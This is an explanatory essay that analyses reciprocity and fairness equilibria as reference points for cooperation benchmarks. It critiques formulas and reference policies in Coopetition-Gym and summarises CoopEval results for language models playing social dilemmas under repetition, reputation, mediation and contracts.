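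In the game with payoffs of 5, 2, 1 and 0, a reciprocity equilibrium can lie strictly between the Nash equilibrium and the social optimum if the players cooperate steadily instead of taking turns. Conditional policies can sustain many outcomes, so a study that uses a reciprocity equilibrium as a reference point should state which one it chose.

### Does reciprocity work in every social dilemma?

*Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas* (Hübner, Schmid et al., 2025) proves that conditional policies can sustain mutual cooperation in a much larger class of games. In each round of its model, two randomly chosen members of a population of *n* players play a game with two actions. The others watch, but each misreads a move with probability *ε*. Under direct reciprocity, players respond to how their partner last acted towards them. Under indirect reciprocity,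 they respond to how their partner last acted towards anyone. Players can also mix the two by considering a partner's encounters with third parties only some of the time.

The proof covers every game in which *R* and *T* are both greater than *P* and *S*. These games include the prisoner's dilemma, chicken and the stag hunt. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is each player's favourite outcome, but cooperating alone is the worst.

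Hübner and colleagues rely on equalizers, policies that fix the partner's payoff whatever the partner does. Generous tit-for-tat with *q* = 3/8 is an equalizer in the running example at a discount factor of 0.8, because each cooperative move raises a player's discounted future payoff by exactly as much as it lowers the immediate one. When everyone plays an equalizer, nobody can gain by deviating, so the policies form a Nash equilibrium. The running example is unusually simple because the effects of the two players' moves add up. In other games, an equalizer generally has to depend on both moves in the partner's previous encounter.

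For games with *T* > *R* and no errors, the threshold for direct reciprocity simplifies to

*δ* = *g*/(*g* + *m*),

where *g* is the larger of *T* − *R* and the distance between *P* and *S*, and *m* is *R* minus the larger of *P* and *S*. Here *δ* is the probability that two players who have just met will meet again. The threshold is 1/2 in the running example, 1/3 in chicken and 3/4 in the game with payoffs of 5, 2, 1 and 0. Permanent punishment gave the same three thresholds for steady cooperation in the earlier sections.

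Indirect reciprocity multiplies *m* by *n* − 1, because everyone who sees a defection can respond to it. With ten players, the threshold in the running example falls from 1/2 to 1/10. If a pair meets again with probability 0.2, the best equilibrium is therefore worth 1 point when players know only their own past encounters and 2 points when they can see everyone's. But this advantage depends on accurate observation. Under the formula that Hübner and colleagues give for games like the running example, the threshold for ten players rises to about 0.15 when observers misread a tenth of moves. If they misread a quarter, indirect reciprocity no longer has an advantage, and at 30 per cent no equalizer can sustain full cooperation through indirect reciprocity alone, however often the players meet.

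The paper's abstract states that reciprocity can sustain "socially optimal outcomes" in all social dilemmas, which is slightly too strong. The proof concerns mutual cooperation, and the game with payoffs of 5, 2, 1 and 0 meets the paper's definition of a social dilemma even though mutual cooperation is not its optimum. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium of a single round, so players can reach it by always cooperating, without reciprocity.

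These equilibria may also be fragile. When Hübner and colleagues simulated 49 players using the same equalizer and one newcomer, 100 randomly chosen newcomer policies all earned about the same. Deviating doesn't change a player's payoff, so other policies can spread by chance.

Pal and colleagues show that an equilibrium can exist without players learning to reach it. They add generalized reciprocity, in which a player who receives help from one person passes it on to another. All three kinds of reciprocity can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium if players meet often enough and, for indirect reciprocity, observe each other accurately enough. But players can forgive far fewer defections under generalized reciprocity. In the running example with 50 players and a discount factor of 0.8, the most they can forgive is 37.5 per cent of defections under direct reciprocity and 1.5 per cent under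 generalized reciprocity.

Pal and colleagues then simulated populations whose members imitated successful peers and occasionally tried new policies, with everyone restricted to one kind of reciprocity. When the probability of meeting again was 0.5, cooperative equilibrium policies took hold only under indirect reciprocity. When it was 0.99, direct reciprocity led to the most cooperation, while generalized reciprocity still led to defection. So even if selfish players could sustain a payoff of 2 in equilibrium, a particular learning process may produce a very different payoff.

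### Players who value kindness

Matthew Rabin's *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993) explains cooperation in games that are not repeated. In Rabin's model, players like to help those who are kind to them and hurt those who are unkind. Whether a move is kind depends on what the player could have done instead, and therefore on what the player expects the other to do.

Let *f*ₐ be A's kindness to B. Given what A expects B to do, A's possible moves give B a range of payoffs. Rabin calls the midpoint between the highest and lowest of these payoffs the equitable payoff, leaving out moves that are worse for one player without being better for the other when he finds the lowest. Then

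*f*ₐ = (B's payoff − equitable payoff) / (highest payoff − lowest payoff),

where the lowest payoff in the denominator includes the wasteful moves. If *f*ᵦ is the kindness that A believes B is showing, A's utility is

A's payoff + *f*ᵦ(1 + *f*ₐ).

The product of *f*ₐ and *f*ᵦ makes players reciprocate, because A gains utility by being kind if B is kind and unkind if B is unkind. A fairness equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this utility and holds correct beliefs, including about what the other believes.

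To see how the stakes matter, multiply every payoff in the running example by *x*. If A expects B to cooperate, A can give B 2*x* by cooperating or 0 by defecting. Neither move is wasteful, since defecting is better for A. The equitable payoff is *x*, so A's kindness is (2*x* − *x*)/2*x* = 1/2 for cooperating and (0 − *x*)/2*x* = −1/2 for defecting. If B expects A to cooperate, B's kindness is also 1/2. A's utility is then

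- 2*x* + 1/2 × 3/2 = 2*x* + 0.75 from cooperating
- 3*x* + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3*x* + 0.25 from defecting.

Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if *x* is at most 1/2. The same calculation for the prisoner's dilemma in Rabin's paper, with payoffs of 6*X*, 4*X*, *X* and 0, gives an upper limit of 1/4 for *X*, the threshold he states.

Mutual defection is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes. Both players are unkind, so defecting yields *x* − 0.25, while cooperating with an unkind partner yields −0.75. If *x* is above 1/2, mutual defection is the only fairness equilibrium, because A would rather defect however likely B is to cooperate. It is therefore the best fairness equilibrium for the payoffs in the original table (*x* = 1). At lower stakes, there is also an equilibrium in which each player cooperates with probability 1/2 + *x*. For *x* = 0.1 that probability is 0.6, so our two agents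 that cooperate at random in 60 per cent of rounds would be in a fairness equilibrium.

These agents have a normalised score of 0.6 whatever the stakes, but the best fairness equilibrium has a score of 1 when *x* is at most 1/2 and 0 when *x* is higher. This dependence on the stakes is reasonable if *x* represents real money, since people may give up a dollar to repay a kindness but not a month's wages. It is a problem if *x* is measured in points the experimenter invented. Counting in tenths of a point should not change the game, but in Rabin's formula it multiplies the payoffs by 10 and leaves the kindness terms unchanged. The researcher would have to multiply those terms by 10 as well, which requires knowing how many points a unit of kindness was originally worth.

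*A Theory of Sequential Reciprocity* (2004), by Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger, extends the idea to games with several moves. Players revise their beliefs about each other's intentions as the game unfolds, and in a sequential reciprocity equilibrium each choice must be the player's best given their beliefs at that point. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger measure kindness in payoff units, without dividing by the range. A's utility is A's payoff plus the product of *Y*, A's kindness to B and the kindness A believes B is showing, where *Y* is A's sensitivity to reciprocity.

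In a single round of the running example, cooperating with a cooperator is now a kindness of *x*, and defecting is −*x*. Cooperating is worth 2*x* + *Yx*² and defecting 3*x* − *Yx*², so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if *x* is at least 1/(2*Y*). Raising the stakes makes cooperation harder to sustain in Rabin's model but easier in this one, because here the value of kindness grows with the square of the payoffs. A study that cites a reciprocity equilibrium should therefore state which model it uses and what sensitivity it assumes.

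The order of moves also matters. Suppose *x* = 1, A moves first, and B copies A's move. A's cooperation then raises B's payoff only from 1 to 2, because B would also defect if A did. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so A's kindness is 0.5, compared with 1 when both move at once. B cooperates only if *Y* is at least 1, twice the sensitivity that simultaneous moves require. In a repeated game, the threats that keep selfish players cooperating can weaken the kindness motive, because cooperation looks less kind when defection would bring retaliation.

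### Pant and Yu's reciprocity term

Pant and Yu (2026), in *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition*, model partners who decide how much to contribute to a joint project, such as two firms or a software platform and its developers. A player compares the partner's current contribution with what the partner usually contributes. If *a* is B's contribution this round and *ā* is B's average contribution over the last *k* rounds, the signal to A is

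*s* = *a* − *ā*.

The model turns the signal into a response, tanh(*κs*), which always lies between −1 and 1, so that even a huge change produces a limited reaction. The constant *κ* sets how sharply the response rises. The response then enters A's utility with several weights:

*λT*(1 + *ωD*) × *ρ*₀*D*^*η* × tanh(*κs*).

Here *D* is how much A depends on B and *T* is how much A trusts B, both between 0 and 1. If A does not trust B at all, the term is zero. *ρ*₀ is A's basic tendency to reciprocate, and *λ*, *ω* and *η* are constants. Trust rises slowly after positive signals and falls faster after negative ones.

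The documentation of Coopetition-Gym's *ReciprocalDilemma-v0*, a two-player environment based on this model, lists *k* as 5 rounds, *ω* as 0.6 and the other constants as 1. With the documentation's example value of *D* = 0.5, the term becomes 0.65*T* × tanh(*s*). Players can contribute from 0 to 100. The table shows the signals that four patterns of contributions produce after a long run at the first level.

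| B's contributions | Signals from the first change on |
|---|---|
| **0 in every round** | always 0 |
| **60 in every round** | always 0 |
| **60, then 40 for good** | −20, −16, −12, −8, −4, then 0 |
| **60, one round at 40, then 60 again** | −20, then +4 for five rounds, then 0 |

The signal responds to changes in B's contribution, not to its level, so a partner who never contributes produces the same signal as one who always contributes 60. If B permanently cuts its contribution, the penalty is gone five rounds later because the lower level has become normal.

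If B cuts its contribution for one round and then returns to 60, A's memory still includes the low round, so B's usual contribution looks generous for the next five rounds. If the formula uses contributions on the 0-to-100 scale, a signal of 4 is enough to bring the response close to its maximum. A's response is then about −1 in the low round and about +1 in each of the next five. With trust held constant, A therefore gains more from the reciprocity term than if B had never cut its contribution.

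### What the term does to the equilibrium

The signal in A's utility depends only on B's contributions, so the reciprocity term adds the same amount to A's utility whatever A contributes this round. A's best contribution is therefore the same as it would be without the term. Pant and Yu calculate the equilibrium by repeatedly finding each player's best contribution while holding the partner's contribution, trust and the history fixed. Because the reciprocity term doesn't affect any of these choices, the procedure gives the same result with *λ* = 1 as with *λ* = 0.

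Rabin's formula gives A an incentive that Pant and Yu's model lacks. Its kindness terms multiply out to *f*ᵦ + *f*ₐ*f*ᵦ. A cannot influence the first term, B's kindness, just as A cannot influence the signal in Pant and Yu's model, so only the product gives A a reason to respond. Pant and Yu could create a similar incentive by multiplying the signal by A's contribution. But this term would be zero whenever B's contribution was constant, so it would give A no reason to keep up a steady level of cooperation.

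Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem either. If A contributes more today, B receives a positive signal and is better off, but B's best contribution does not change, for the same reason as before. A could still influence B in two ways, but neither requires the new term. B gives more weight to A's payoff when B trusts A, although trust does not change when contributions are constant. B's policy could also reward higher contributions, but this would be the ordinary reciprocity of conditional policies.

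Pant and Yu nevertheless derive a critical value of *ρ*₀, above which they state that a cooperative equilibrium exists:

*ρ** = *c*′/(*λT*(1 + *ωD*)*κ*),

where *c*′ is the marginal cost of cooperating. In the proof, the marginal benefit of A's contribution includes the rate at which the signal to A rises with that contribution. The next line leaves this factor out, which amounts to setting it to 1. By the definition of the signal it is 0, so there is no marginal benefit and no value of *ρ*₀ is high enough.

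The threshold has another problem even if we accept the 1. The proof first assumes *D* = 1, which makes the factor *D*^*η* equal to 1, and then gives a general formula without putting the factor back. With a marginal cost of 1, trust of 0.8, *D* = 0.5 and the environment's constants, the stated threshold is 0.96, but including the missing factor raises it to 1.92. The environment's value of *ρ*₀ is 1, so it meets the stated threshold but not the corrected one.

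Pant and Yu report that cooperation emerged in 97.5 per cent of the 15,625 parameter settings they simulated, but this is weak evidence that the reciprocity term produced it. Each player's utility also includes a share of the partner's payoff, which alone can make cooperation worthwhile. The model's definition also almost guarantees that some of the other tests pass. For example, responses to defection are negative in every setting, but the response function gives a negative result whenever the signal is negative.

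The environment's documentation uses another version, which multiplies the player's basic payoff by a reciprocity factor instead of adding a term to it. This does not change the best contribution in a single round either, as long as the factor is positive and depends only on the partner's contributions. When B cuts its contribution, the formula makes the signal to A negative and so lowers A's reward, although according to the documentation the defector's own reward falls. A therefore loses twice, from B's lower contribution and from the penalty. Anyone using the environment should check which version its code applies before calculating a reference.

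Pant and Yu's benchmark uses a "reciprocity equilibrium" as the low reference for environments of this type and a policy called "bounded reciprocity" as the high one. They describe agents that fall below the low reference as having missed even the non-cooperative equilibrium. This makes sense if the reference comes from a procedure in which the reciprocity term cancels out. But a game theorist would expect the reverse, since an equilibrium with conditional policies can reach the social optimum if players are patient enough. Agents that "match the reciprocity equilibrium" could therefore be cooperating fully or hardly at all.

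### Material or transformed payoffs?

Material payoffs are the points in the original game. Transformed payoffs also include whatever else the model assumes players value, such as kindness or the partner's success. Researchers have to decide which payoffs determine the players' incentives and which measure the result.

To keep the example simple, suppose that each player in the running prisoner's dilemma values the partner's points at 0.6 of their own, as they might under Pant and Yu's dependence weight *D*. The transformed payoffs are:

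| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3.2, 3.2 | 1.8, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1.8 | 1.6, 1.6 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. The players are not reciprocating, since each would cooperate even with a constant defector. The change happens at a weight of 1/2, where the 2 points the partner gains from cooperation, counted at half, equal the 1 point the player gives up.

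The agents that average 1.6 material points average 1.6 + 0.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 transformed points. Their score depends on whether the references, here mutual defection and mutual cooperation, are in the same units:

| Observed payoff | References | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Material, 1.6** | Material, 1 and 2 | 0.6 |
| **Transformed, 2.56** | Transformed, 1.6 and 3.2 | 0.6 |
| **Transformed, 2.56** | Material, 1 and 2 | 1.56 |
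| **Material, 1.6** | Transformed, 1.6 and 3.2 | 0 |

Mixing the two kinds of payoff can make the same behaviour look better than the optimum or no better than mutual defection.

The two consistent comparisons agree here because the transformation multiplies the pair's total by the same number in every outcome. With Rabin's kindness terms, that number varies between outcomes, so the comparisons can disagree. Suppose two agents take turns exploiting each other, and we apply his formula to each round separately with *x* = 1. They average 1.5 material points, for a score of 0.5. In transformed payoffs, the exploiter gets 3.25 and the exploited player −0.75, for an average of 1.25. Mutual defection gives each player 0.75 and mutual cooperation 2.75, so the score is only 0.25. It is lower because the transformed payoffs include the resentment that Rabin's model attributes to exploited players.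 Including it may be appropriate for people but is hard to justify for agents trained only on their own points.

For a claim about cooperation, it is usually best to measure everything in material payoffs, even if the agents trained on something else. The researcher can calculate an equilibrium with the transformed utilities, but should work out the material payoffs of its policies before comparing them with the agents' results. In the example with a weight of 0.6, the equilibrium payoff is 3.2 in transformed points and 2 in material ones.

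The low reference depends on the question. If a researcher wants to know whether agents do better than selfish players, the low reference should be the static Nash payoff of the material game, which is 1. If the question is whether the agents learned to play well under the reward they received, the low reference should be the equilibrium of the transformed game, which is worth 2 material points. Two agents that cooperate fully under this reward score 1 point above selfish play but only match the equilibrium of their training game, so their payoffs are not evidence that they learned to reciprocate.

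This matters in Coopetition-Gym because the same environment can train agents on three rewards: their own payoff; their own payoff plus a weighted share of their partners' payoffs and terms such as reciprocity; or the average payoff of all players. Pant and Yu use the second in their standard evaluation. Their percentage gap is consistent only if the returns of the algorithm and the reference policy are calculated with the same reward, and gaps calculated with different rewards are not directly comparable. Reporting the material payoffs of the agents and the reference policy would make all three training conditions comparable.

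## How do current benchmarks use the references, and what do they find?

Two benchmarks from 2026 obtain their references differently. Coopetition-Gym v1 trains reinforcement-learning agents in environments where actions have lasting effects, so software has to calculate the references. CoopEval has language models play small games whose references anyone can read from the payoff tables. CoopEval appeared at ICML, a peer-reviewed conference, while Coopetition-Gym's results come from a preprint by the benchmark's own developers.

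### Coopetition-Gym's seven reference policies

Pant and Yu divide their twenty environments into four groups of five. In the first group, the links between the players' payoffs are fixed. In the others, the players' actions also change how much they trust each other, how loyal they are to a team, or how they reciprocate. The software calculates seven reference policies from the environments' parameters:

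| Environments | Reference policies | Reference for the percentage gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Interdependence** | Nash equilibrium | Nash equilibrium |
| **Trust** | Best replies that take trust into account | The same policy |
| **Collective action** | Low: Nash equilibrium. High: "loyalty" and "social optimum" | Loyalty (high) |
| **Reciprocity** | Low: reciprocity equilibrium. High: bounded reciprocity | Bounded reciprocity (high) |

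The loyalty and social-optimum policies are equivalent, so there are really six different references.

The percentage gap uses only one reference per environment, and its role changes from group to group. Take ISAC, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately from its own reward. Pant and Yu's average returns (total rewards per episode) give these gaps:

| Environments | Average return of the reference | Average return of ISAC | Gap |
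|---|---|---|---|
| **Interdependence** | 19,095 | 65,364 | +242% |
| **Trust** | 67,760 | 65,496 | −3% |
| **Collective action** | 1,295,480 | 1,272,300 | −2% |

The first two gaps are rough, because the reference averages cover four environments and ISAC's cover five. The first gap is measured from an equilibrium and the third from a supposed maximum, so the difference between them is not evidence that ISAC did far better in the first group. If measured from the low reference, ISAC's gap in the collective-action environments would be about +1,500 per cent.

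Pant and Yu describe the reciprocity pair without explaining how the software calculates it. They say only that equilibria in these environments require numerical computation. Coopetition-Gym's page on *ReciprocalDilemma-v0* gives the payoff equations but mentions neither policy, and the front page of the documentation describes benchmarks for the reciprocity environments as forthcoming. The procedure in Pant and Yu's separate report on reciprocity is an obvious candidate for the low reference, but the reciprocity term does not affect the equilibrium it finds. The length of the players' memory is also unclear, because the preprint gives it as 5 rounds in a list of constants and 10 in its description of *ReciprocalDilemma-v0*. Anyone who wants to use this pair would have to look for the calculation in the released code.

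Tit-for-tat, which here matches the partner's last contribution, is a more transparent reference point. It averaged 110,098 in the reciprocity environments, a higher average than twelve of the sixteen learning algorithms achieved. ISAC averaged 122,285, and COMA, the best algorithm, averaged 126,145.

### Checking the free-riding equilibrium

For the collective-action environments, Pant and Yu give a formula for the equilibrium in which players free-ride on each other's effort. Four players each contribute between 0 and 50 units of effort. If *X* is their total effort, the team produces 25*X*^0.7, which the players share equally. Each player loses 1 point for every unit of effort they contribute.

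An extra unit of effort raises that player's own share by

(25 × 0.7 / 4) × *X*^(−0.3) = 4.375*X*^(−0.3).

A selfish player adds effort as long as this is more than the cost of 1. In equilibrium the two are equal, so

*X* = 4.375^(1/0.3) ≈ 137.

With productivity *ω*, exponent *β*, cost *c* and *n* players, the general formula for the group's total contribution is *X* = (*ωβ*/(*nc*))^(1/(1 − *β*)). Pant and Yu print the same expression, but present it as each player's contribution and give its value as 3.53. The expression equals 137, and the condition it comes from determines the group's total, so four identical players contribute about 34 each.

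3.53 also cannot be a Nash equilibrium. If each player contributed only that much, a player who added one more unit of effort would gain 1.98 points and lose 1, so everyone would want to contribute more.

The condition determines only the total contribution, so unequal splits such as 50, 50, 37 and 0 are also equilibria. The group's payoff is the same in all of them, so the group has a single low reference, but each player's low reference depends on which equilibrium is chosen.

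At the social optimum, every player contributes the maximum of 50, because an extra unit would still add about 3.6 points to the team's output. Free-riders in this game contribute about two thirds of the optimal amount, although Pant and Yu describe the equilibrium contribution as an order of magnitude below the optimum.

The error greatly affects a normalised score. The next table compares the two possible low references, using the payoff at full contribution as the high reference.

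| Contribution per player | Payoff per player | Score if 3.53 is the low reference | Score if 34.24 is the low reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3.53** | 36.4 | 0 | −2.87 |
| **Random, from 0 to 50** | 130.5 | 0.56 | −0.71 |
| **34.24** | 161.4 | 0.74 | 0 |
| **42** | 183.7 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| **50** | 205.0 | 1 | 1 |

With the printed value, four players who free-ride perfectly would appear to achieve 74 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. Players who pick their contributions at random would appear to achieve more than half, although they do worse than the free-riders.

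Pant and Yu's reported returns fit neither 3.53 nor 34.24 as the low reference policy's contribution, so they do not show which value the software uses. If the policy contributed 3.53 in this game, random play would earn more than three times as much as the low reference, but in the reported averages it earned 28 per cent less. If the policy contributed 34.24, it would earn 79 per cent of the high reference in a four-player game, or 25 per cent in the equivalent six-player game, but the reported figure is 6 per cent.

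The most likely explanation is that the environments do not use this payoff formula with these constants. Pant and Yu describe *TeamProduction-v0*, the simplest of the five, as having a different production rule and a bonus when contributions pass a threshold. In *ApacheProject-v0*, modelled on an open-source software community, the high reference is about 91,000 points per step, whereas five players contributing the maximum would together earn about 940 under the formula. A researcher who needs a low reference for these environments should therefore compute best replies in the environment itself.

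### The exceeded ceiling

ISAC earned more than the "upper bound" in all five collective-action environments:

| Environment | High reference | ISAC | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***ApacheProject-v0*** | 5,484,826 | 5,539,736 | +1.00% |
| ***CoalitionFormation-v0*** | 421,152 | 424,560 | +0.81% |
| ***LoyaltyTeam-v0*** | 123,359 | 124,120 | +0.62% |
| ***PublicGoods-v0*** | 182,166 | 183,372 | +0.66% |
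| ***TeamProduction-v0*** | 89,390 | 90,548 | +1.29% |

Pant and Yu introduce the high reference as a social optimum, but later define it as the best return of any policy that takes the same action at every step. When past actions affect later payoffs, a policy that varies its actions can do better. The high reference may therefore be lower than the true social optimum, which no policy can beat on the measure that defines it.

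For example, suppose a game lasts 100 rounds, and each contribution costs the group 1 point now and returns 2 points in the next round. If the group contributes in every round, it earns 99 × 2 − 100 = 98 points, the most it can earn with a fixed action. If it skips the last contribution, whose return would come after the game ends, it earns 99. That is about 1 per cent above the "upper bound", which is similar to ISAC's margin.

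In Coopetition-Gym, a player's loyalty depends on how much it contributed over several past steps, and loyalty raises the player's reward. According to the documentation, players observe how far the episode has progressed, so they could learn to stop building loyalty near the end.

Pant and Yu likewise attribute the result to adaptive sequences of actions. ISAC was ahead in every environment with every random seed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They also tested whether an agent could exploit its partners late in an episode. An agent that stopped cooperating partway through did not gain at the others' expense in any of the 504 tests. However, these tests started from fixed contributions of half the endowment, not from ISAC's policies. Pant and Yu also looked for one agent gaining while others lost, whereas in the 100-round example the whole group gains by stopping early.

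History dependence alone does not explain the result. Under the printed formulas for team output and loyalty, contributing the maximum at every step gives the group the highest possible output and builds loyalty as fast as possible. No other sequence of actions could earn more in total, so the best fixed action would set the upper limit on the group's payoff. ISAC's agents instead settled at 35 to 45 per cent cooperation. This is further evidence that the environments use payoff rules other than the printed ones, and any test of the history explanation has to use those rules.

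Unequal contributions could also explain why ISAC's agents beat the benchmark's fixed-action policies, in which all agents contribute the same share of their endowment. If an unequal division of labour is more productive, ISAC's agents could earn a higher return without varying their actions over time. One could test this by having each agent repeat its average contribution at every step. If the return stayed above the reference, unequal contributions would be enough to explain the excess. If it fell below, timing or responses to the other agents must matter.

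The size of the excess is uncertain too. The five high references in the table average about 1,260,000, but another table in the preprint gives their average as 1,295,480, which is higher than ISAC's average. On a scale where the reported low average is 0 and the high average is 1, ISAC scores 1.01 with the first figure and 0.98 with the second. *ApacheProject-v0* accounts for 87 per cent of ISAC's total return over the five environments, so a discrepancy in that environment alone could change whether ISAC's average is above or below the high reference.

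The best fixed action is still a useful reference if it is labelled as such, and it can be hard to beat. Coopetition-Gym's documentation reports that in an earlier evaluation of the interdependence and trust environments, contributing half the endowment at every step outperformed all the learning algorithms. A policy that beats the best fixed action gains something by varying its actions, but the comparison doesn't show how close the policy is to the social optimum.

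### Does beating Nash reveal a cooperative equilibrium?

Pant and Yu state that a positive gap from the Nash policy means an algorithm has found a cooperative equilibrium better than the non-cooperative one, but a payoff can't show that the players are in equilibrium. In the free-riding game, four players who always contribute 50 earn 205 points each, above the equilibrium payoff of 161.4. If one of them stops contributing, that player earns 208.5 and the other three earn 158.5 each. Full contribution is an equilibrium among selfish players only if the others would respond to such a deviation, and the average payoff under full contribution is the same whether or not they would.

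The standard training reward offers a simpler explanation for high contributions, because it includes a weighted share of the partners' payoffs. If each player in the free-riding game values the others' points at *D* times its own, an extra unit of effort is worth (1 + 3*D*) × 4.375*X*^(−0.3) to that player. When *D* is above 0.04, this is more than the 1 point the player gives up, even if everyone already contributes 50, so each player does best to contribute the maximum whatever the others do. For comparison, Pant and Yu set the weights at 0.64 and 0.86 in their model of a joint venture between Samsung and Sony.

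Agents trained this way can exceed the original game's Nash payoff just by learning the equilibrium of their training game. Pant and Yu call cooperation that comes from the design of the reward "implicit cooperation", which describes this result better than saying the agents discovered a cooperative equilibrium in the original game.

They also estimate the share of each algorithm's return that is due to the partner terms, by subtracting the return under private reward from the return under the standard reward and dividing by the latter. The median share in the collective-action environments is 59.7 per cent. However, if each return is measured in the reward used for training, this share can be large even when behaviour does not change. In the previous section's example, a weight of 0.6 turns the cooperating agents' 2 material points into 3.2, so the formula attributes (3.2 − 2)/3.2 = 37.5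 per cent of the reward to the partner term.

With *n* identical players who behave the same way under both rewards, the share is (*n* − 1)*D*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*D*). For four players and a weight *D* of 0.5, this is 60 per cent, almost exactly the reported median. If *D* is 1, the share is 1 − 1/*n*, which matches the relationship Pant and Yu report between the share and the number of agents. The partner terms may well have changed what the agents did, but these figures could arise even if they did not. Comparing material payoffs under the two training rewards would show whether behaviour changed.

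Another part of the benchmark comes closer to a test of equilibrium. Pant and Yu have all agents contribute the same fixed share, then halve one agent's contribution and check whether that agent gains while the others lose. But they point out that every algorithm gets the same result, because the test uses fixed actions instead of the trained policies. To test whether a learned policy is in equilibrium, a researcher has to hold the partners' trained policies fixed and search for a better reply.

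### CoopEval's four games

Tewolde and colleagues keep the games and models the same and change only the rules under which the models interact. Six language models, including versions of Gemini with and without reasoning, play four social dilemmas in every possible match-up.

One game is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the running example. Another is the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. Otherwise, the player who named the lower price receives that price plus $2, and the other receives the lower price minus $2. Each player therefore wants to undercut the other by a dollar, and the only equilibrium is for both to name $2.

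In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. They choose at the same time:

| | Second player shares | Second player keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **First player invests** | 10, 10 | 0, 20 |
| **First player does not invest** | 6, 2 | 4, 4 |

The second player always does better by keeping the returns, so a first player who expects this does not invest. The fourth game is a public goods game in which each of three players starts with 1 point and can contribute it to a pool. The pool grows by half and is then divided equally.

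Universal defection, which scores 0, is easy to defend as the low reference because it is the only equilibrium of each stage game. Universal cooperation, which scores 1, can also be an equilibrium outcome when the games are repeated. If players punish any deviation with permanent defection, cooperation requires the continuation probability in the third column below.

| Game | Payoffs for scores of 0 and 1 | Continuation probability needed | Individual scores when one player exploits cooperation | Group score |
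|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 2, −1 | 0.5 |
| **Traveller's dilemma ($4 against $5)** | 2 and 5 | 0.25 | 1.33, 0 | 0.67 |
| **Trust game** | 4 and 10 | 0.625 | 2.67, −0.67 | 1 |
| **Public goods (one free-rider)** | 1 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 2, 0, 0 | 0.67 |

The benchmark's continuation probability of 0.8 is high enough for selfish players to cooperate in all four games, so any shortfall from 1 by the models under repetition is not due to the future mattering too little.

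### Five ways to make cooperation rational

Besides repetition, CoopEval tests two kinds of reputation, in which players meet new partners and see some of each partner's history. It also tests mediation and contracts.

A mediator announces in advance how it will play for anyone who delegates the decision to it. In the prisoner's dilemma, it could promise to cooperate if both players delegate and to defect for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse for A than defecting. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating too and 1 by defecting. If B plays its own move, the mediator defects for A, so A earns the same either way.

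Contracts let players agree on payments that depend on their actions. If a player who defects against a cooperator has to pay that cooperator 2 points, the defector gets 1 point instead of 3, and the cooperator gets 2 instead of 0. Whatever the other player does, cooperating now earns 2 points and defecting earns 1.

Tewolde and colleagues' folk theorem for repetition also holds for the other mechanisms. Under suitable conditions, each mechanism can sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game.

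The theorem does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under both repetition and reputation. With the mediator just described, a player gains nothing by delegating if the other defects without delegating. If a contract needs everyone's approval and the players vote simultaneously, it is also an equilibrium for all to reject it and defect, because no single vote can change the result. However, Tewolde and colleagues note that some versions of contracts can exclude outcomes with low welfare.

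Scores of 0 and 1 are therefore both compatible with equilibrium play in most of these settings. The score measures how much of the gain the models obtained, but it does not distinguish models that failed to find an equilibrium from models that settled on a poor one.

### What the models achieved

CoopEval's lead author gives the average scores in a later overview of the project. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, reports them first for a population with equal shares of the six models and then after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs become more common:

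| | Equal shares | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| **No mechanism** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

These averages are comparable because no mechanism adds points to the game, although payments under contracts lifted one model's own score to 1.14.

Without a mechanism, only GPT-4o cooperated, in about half of its moves. About 8 per cent of all moves were therefore cooperative, which in the prisoner's dilemma gives a score of 0.08, close to the reported average of 0.072 over all four games. That average therefore mostly reflects the benefit GPT-4o provided, largely to models that did not cooperate in return. The score falls when selection removes GPT-4o.

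Reputation did much worse than repetition. The average was 0.321 when models saw a partner's own recent interactions, and only 0.227 when they could also trace the histories of that partner's earlier partners, even though the extra information should make it easier to distinguish a player who exploits others from one who punishes exploiters. Tewolde suggests that the models found the longer histories hard to interpret, and reports that they expressed uncertainty about other players far more often under reputation than under any other mechanism. He also cautions that the ranking applies to these particular implementations. For instance, the reputation systems gave the models no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour.

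Selection in the simulation changes how common each model is, while the models' behaviour stays the same. The rise in score from 0.587 to 0.992 under repetition therefore does not mean that any model learned to cooperate more.

Tit-for-tat and constant defection show how this works in the prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.8. Two tit-for-tat players earn 2 points a round each, and two defectors earn 1 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 0.8 and the defector 1.4. If half the population plays tit-for-tat at the start, tit-for-tat players average 1.4 points and defectors 1.2, so tit-for-tat spreads until it takes over, and the population's score rises from 0.3 to 1. If a fifth of the population plays tit-for-tat at the start, tit-for-tat players average 1.04 points and defectors 1.08, so defection takes over and the score falls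 to 0.

The outcome after selection can therefore depend on the starting population. CoopEval starts with equal shares of six models. Cooperative models had the advantage in that population, which is encouraging for the mechanisms, but starting with more defectors might produce a different outcome.

### Equal sums in the trust game

In the trust game, the players get 10 points each if they cooperate. If the second player exploits the first, the first gets 0 and the second gets 20. Both outcomes total 20 points, so both are social optima by the default welfare measure. Under exploitation, the players' individual scores are −0.67 and 2.67, which average to 1, the same group score as when they share equally.

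This can also happen in equilibrium. The first player can secure 4 points a round by never investing. If the first player always invests and the second keeps everything in just under 60 per cent of rounds, the first player averages slightly more than 4 points and the second almost 16. Patient players can sustain this arrangement, and its group score is exactly 1.

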